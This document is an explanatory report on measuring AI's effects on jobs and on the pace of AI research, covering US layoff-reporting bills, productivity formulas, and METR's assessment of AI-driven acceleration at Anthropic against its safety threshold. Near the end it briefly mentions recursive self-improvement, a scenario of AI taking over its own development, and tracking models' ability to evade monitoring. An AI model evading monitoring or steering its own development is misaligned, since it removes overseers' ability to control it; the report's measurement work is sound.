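| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bills in both houses of Congress | Quarterly figures on layoffs, retraining and hiring tied to AI, from major companies and federal agencies |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Senate bill, with a hearing in July 2026 | New questions in federal surveys, voluntary data from companies, and whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff |

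Giella reports the status of the notice rules in the three states. Both houses of New York's legislature passed the state's second measure, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). At the end of August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella's December list doesn't mention it, which suggests it wasn't yet law.

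The U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) went to the Senate HELP Committee on 5 November 2025, the day it was introduced. Three representatives introduced a House version in June 2026. The quarterly schedule in the table comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). Prospects for any such bill are uncertain. Of the federal AI bills in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), only one had become law by 3 August, and it concerns intimate images published without consent.

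Nearly all these measures share a weakness because they rely on the employer to name the cause. For example, no employer ticked the box on New York's form in its first year. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks that until the state explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The Clarity Act's figures would go into a public report, so companies would have the same reasons to leave AI out.

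David Shargel of the law firm Bracewell (2026), however, warned that companies could face "serious repercussions" if regulators conclude that they misled shareholders. Mandatory reporting could add to the pressure not to mislead them. A company that credited AI in front of investors and then told the Labor Department that AI had eliminated no jobs would have created contradictory records. It could avoid this by giving accurate accounts to both or by not mentioning AI to either.

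Procter & Gamble, one of the companies whose cuts made headlines, plans to shrink its supply workforce by 2030, partly through warehouse robots. Any mass layoff that resulted would qualify under New York's wording, which covers automation. Under a rule limited to AI, that would depend on whether the company regards its robots as AI. Quarterly reports would at least record the job losses as they happened, whereas Challenger appears to have counted the whole plan in one month.

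Klarna's job losses would be harder to capture. Its headcount fell mainly because it didn't replace people who left, so it had few layoffs to report, and most of its customer service agents worked for contractors. To report how many jobs AI had displaced, Klarna would have to estimate how many people it would otherwise have hired, and nobody could audit that estimate. GovAI raises the same concern about the bills in general, questioning whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

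Some proposals for the statistical agencies avoid the problem by not asking employers for a cause. At the July hearing, Palagashvili suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file, to show which jobs are growing or shrinking. She also proposed linking firms' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and pay. A company gains little by slanting its answers if it doesn't know what statisticians will compare them with.

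Linked records still wouldn't show what would have happened without AI, because firms that adopt it tend to be more productive to begin with. But they would reflect hiring that never happened, which layoff notices can't. The PREPARE Act, from the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, partly takes this approach by having the Labor Department track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. Its voluntary data-sharing is the weaker part, since the companies with the most flattering numbers have the most reason to volunteer. Another witness, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions so that "we compare apples to apples".

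### Whether to wait for better data

Supporters of early action argue that good data will come after the damage is done. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who once built internet platforms, said he "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did" (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, collected such endorsements for a bill that would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net.

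The evidence on young workers supports Goldman's point. Their employment in exposed occupations began to fall around the end of 2022, but the Stanford researchers didn't publish the finding until August 2025. A legislature that insisted on proof would have waited nearly three years for a result whose cause economists still dispute. California's first quarterly summary can't appear before the second half of 2027, and New York's yearly reports would probably lag behind changes in the use of AI tools, which can double in six months.

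GovAI warns that overreacting to fears of job loss could misallocate resources, but it gives equal weight to the danger of preparing too little. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee why he expects change to be slow. Factories got the largest gains from electricity only after their owners learned to reorganise production around it, and he expects generative AI to follow the same course. If he is right, waiting for data would do less harm than Goldman fears.

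The unreliable 100 million figure could misdirect a law. The HELP staff's table puts fast food and counter workers at the top. A training fund that followed it would begin with restaurants, where only about 8% of employers used AI at the end of 2025, and would rank cashiers, at 59%, as more threatened than software developers, at 54%. This order is close to the reverse of where AI is changing work now, though it might still prove right over ten years, because the staff included robots in their estimates.

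The reliability of these figures matters more for some laws than for others. A training programme needs reliable figures on who is affected to choose whom to train, but unemployment insurance doesn't, because people can qualify whether or not AI caused their job loss. In October Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill under which unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Wyden presented the bill as a response to the fear of AI job losses, but nobody would have to decide how many losses AI had caused.

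A trigger this simple may never fire for the harm that researchers have the best evidence of, the fall in young workers' employment. Unemployment is 4.0% and would have to more than double to set it off. The fall that the Stanford researchers measured amounts to roughly 0.3% of all jobs, and graduates who have never been hired have not lost a job.

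## How these figures enter forecasts of growth and AI progress

Forecasters multiply these figures together, so an error in one carries through to the result. Many forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth use the same formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If paperwork makes up 10% of the cost of everything an economy produces, and AI makes paperwork 20% cheaper, the same output costs 2% less. This calculation is a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates gains in one part of an economy to the gain for the whole. The St. Louis Fed's estimate from workers' time savings uses the same calculation, with hours in place of tasks.

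### Ten years of growth from three numbers

The best-known low forecast comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025). He took the share of tasks exposed to AI, about 20%, from the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. He assumed that 23% of those tasks would be worth automating within ten years, based on a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues, which compared the cost of a system with the wages it would save. Two experiments, on writing and customer support, suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14%.

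0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

This is the total gain over ten years. Acemoglu thinks even that may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that AI learns easily. According to MIT Sloan, he estimates that economic output will rise by closer to 1% over the decade, while Goldman Sachs forecasts 7%. Output rises more than productivity in his estimate because firms also invest more.

Replacing one input at a time with an estimate from 2025 or 2026 shows how far the answer can move.

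| Input changed | Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu) | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Exposure, from Chopra and colleagues' share of wages | 11.7% | 23% | 14% | 0.4% |
| Exposure, from the HELP staff's 97 million jobs | 64% | 23% | 14% | 2.1% |
| Share worth automating, from workers' hours with AI in mid-2026 | 20% | 41% | 14% | 1.2% |
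| Cost saving, from technical workers' reported speed-up in 2026 | 20% | 23% | 36% | 1.6% |
| The highest value of each | 64% | 41% | 36% | 9.3% |

The HELP staff's estimate is weak, and the 36% assumes that every worker gains as much as METR's median technical respondent, who reported working three times as fast. The 41% has better support. American workers spent 6.3% of their hours with AI in the second quarter of 2026, and by their own reports that work would have taken about 8% of all hours without it. If all of that work falls within the 20% that Acemoglu counted as exposed, people already use AI for 41% of the exposed work, compared with the 23% he had allowed for after ten years.

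Workers reported saving 26% of their time on such work, almost the same as Acemoglu's figure of 27% of labour costs. His forecast therefore looks too low mainly because people have taken up AI faster than he assumed. It could still prove right if workers greatly overestimate their savings, as METR's first trial suggests some do. Halving the reported savings would reduce the 1.2% to 0.6%, but even then the gain he forecast for a decade would have arrived by mid-2026.

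The formula also counts only cheaper ways to do existing tasks, so it leaves out things like new products and faster discoveries. And it is an approximation that works only for small savings. If AI did 40% of an engineer's work at no cost, the formula would give a gain of 40%, but the engineer would finish the same work in 60% of the time, a gain of 67%.

### Why instant coding would not make engineers much faster

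Savings that large matter most in forecasts of AI research. AI companies build models largely by writing and running code, so if AI speeds up that work, the next model arrives sooner and writes code even faster. This loop could end in recursive self-improvement, where AI designs its own successors. Companies rarely publish how fast their research is moving, but they do publish the share of their code that AI writes, so forecasters treat that share as a sign of how far the loop has progressed.

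For large savings the exact calculation is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for programs that run partly on many processors at once:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI affects, measured before AI, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of working time affected (p) | That part 3× faster | That part 10× faster | That part instant |
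|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4× | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| 60% | 1.7× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 80% | 2.1× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 2.7× | 6.9× | 20× |

If coding takes 40% of an engineer's time, even instant coding makes the engineer less than 1.7 times as fast, because the meetings, planning and checking remain. The share of code written by AI is neither the fraction of work time that AI speeds up (p) nor the size of that speedup (s). With an AI share of 80%, coding could be barely faster than before or ten times as fast.

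Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code, which raises AI's share of the code without raising useful output much. One reader replied that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of the code they merge, and that a productivity gain of less than fourfold would be surprising if AI wrote 90% of the code.

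A better objection to the low ceiling is that p is rising, because agents no longer only write code. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for a week had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

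Anthropic also tested judgement by picking 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude and having models propose the next step from the same point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's proposal better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because the researcher had gone wrong in every case, the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The rise over five months is more informative and suggests that the part of the job AI can't speed up is shrinking.

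### Working backwards from eight times the code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate a speed-up from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. Kwa (2026) started from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model in which more code always helps, but with diminishing returns.

If AI speeds up nothing except coding, the model gives:

researcher speed-up = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

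The answer barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. It is more sensitive to the share of time spent coding, which Kwa sets at half, based on what colleagues find reasonable. At 40%, the answer is 2.3. Kwa rejects the extreme case, equivalent to Amdahl's law, in which extra code is useless unless other work grows with it. In that case, if coding was half the job, researchers who divided their time sensibly could at most double their code, but Anthropic's code output rose eightfold.

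AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines, and correcting for a value in the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth, because Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. The model also doesn't account for people writing code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on an estimate of about 2.5 times for coding alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

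### What staff surveys measure

Companies can skip these conversions by asking staff how much AI helps. In 2025 Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the median estimate was a 100% gain, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI.

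Dario Amodei gave a much lower number than the staff did. On a podcast in February, he said coding models were speeding up the company's overall progress by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. That progress also depends on how many chips the company has, while the staff were describing only their own output.

Even answers about a person's own output can mean several things. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguished how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI from how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to be equally useful. If a researcher's week included a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand, the first number is larger than the second. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought the second was only about 1.55 and that well-informed Anthropic employees would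 put it nearer 1.5 than 4.

Two months later Anthropic said the poll had asked about projects people would have worked on anyway, which removes some of this ambiguity. It also said it expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold, but didn't estimate how much lower.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier round of the staff survey in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the survey offered little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people are bad at estimating their own gains. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this on its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model could do so.

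Usage records aren't much more precise. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 sessions that seven of its own staff had run in Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The estimates cover only tasks for which staff chose to use Claude Code, so METR treats them as an upper limit.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

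Anthropic needs the speed-up for its safety policy, which treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a danger sign. Getting there takes another conversion, because research depends on computing power as well as people. Greenblatt's formula is:

research speed-up = (staff speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

With the same computing power, staff who work four times as fast make research about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. His own estimate, that staff work 1.55 times as fast, would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents in this calculation are guesses, and he considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible in place of the 0.55 applied to staff speed. With those values, the claimed fourfold speedup would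 make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, a range that includes Anthropic's threshold.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and conceded that Anthropic might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

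The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

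The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Good scores can also overstate usefulness. An entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

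Whether these numbers cross the threshold depends on whether the total pace has to double or AI alone has to double it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI made the company about 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one. This calculation ignores the little help from AI that the old pace already included. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wasn't on the team, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

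Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. News reports left out some of the remaining detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, without METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

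### How the forecasts have done

Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In October 2025 his median date for full automation of research engineering at the leading company was around the start of 2032. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's figures imply about 1.7 by October. By Greenblatt's formula, that means staff working about 3.5 times as fast, close to the fourfold gain he had called very unlikely in April. He wrote then that if he came to believe in a fourfold gain, his median for AI that fully automates coding would move from four years away to 1.3 years away. But models improved between April and October, so his April estimate may have been right when he made it.

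In February, Kwa published a simple model that predicted AI research would be 99% automated around 2032, and it is too early to check that forecast. By July he guessed that the overall speed-up at Anthropic would reach a factor of two "in the next year or so". METR's estimate of the total speed-up reached that level within four months, though the part due to AI probably hadn't.

Forecasts that extended a short burst of progress erred in the other direction. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would happen if the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every month, as it briefly seemed to after Mythos Preview appeared in April. At that rate, AI would have been able to complete tasks more than five working years long by the end of 2026. The post correctly called this unlikely. In October, METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to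 the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also finds METR's result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Neither shows that the trend will hold. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

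### Training compute and better indicators

Forecasters outside the companies also have to estimate how much computing power went into each model. They then attribute any improvement that computing power doesn't explain to better methods. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that public estimates for its models had typically been too high. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

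Overestimating how much computing power a model used makes better methods look less important than they are. Suppose a model performs as well as one that would have needed 1,000 units of computing power with last year's methods. If outsiders think it used 100 units, they credit better methods with a tenfold gain. If it really used 20, the gain was fiftyfold. An error that inflated every model's estimate by the same factor would leave the estimated growth rate unchanged, but an error that grew over time would distort it.

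The split matters to the forecasts because faster staff speed up research but not the purchase of chips. If research accounted for 85% of progress instead of Greenblatt's two thirds, making staff four times as fast would make overall progress almost 2 times as fast, rather than 1.75 times. Kaplan describes algorithmic progress as the dominant source of recent gains, though he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

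Kaplan was answering a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to pace AI development partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's example that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability.

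Kaplan would also track models' ability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Forecasters have been trying to infer that speedup from AI's share of code. Kwa wants companies to measure the quality of their code and how researchers divide their time, while Greenblatt wants an outside body to survey employees who understand exactly what the question means. All of these proposals depend on data that companies control.
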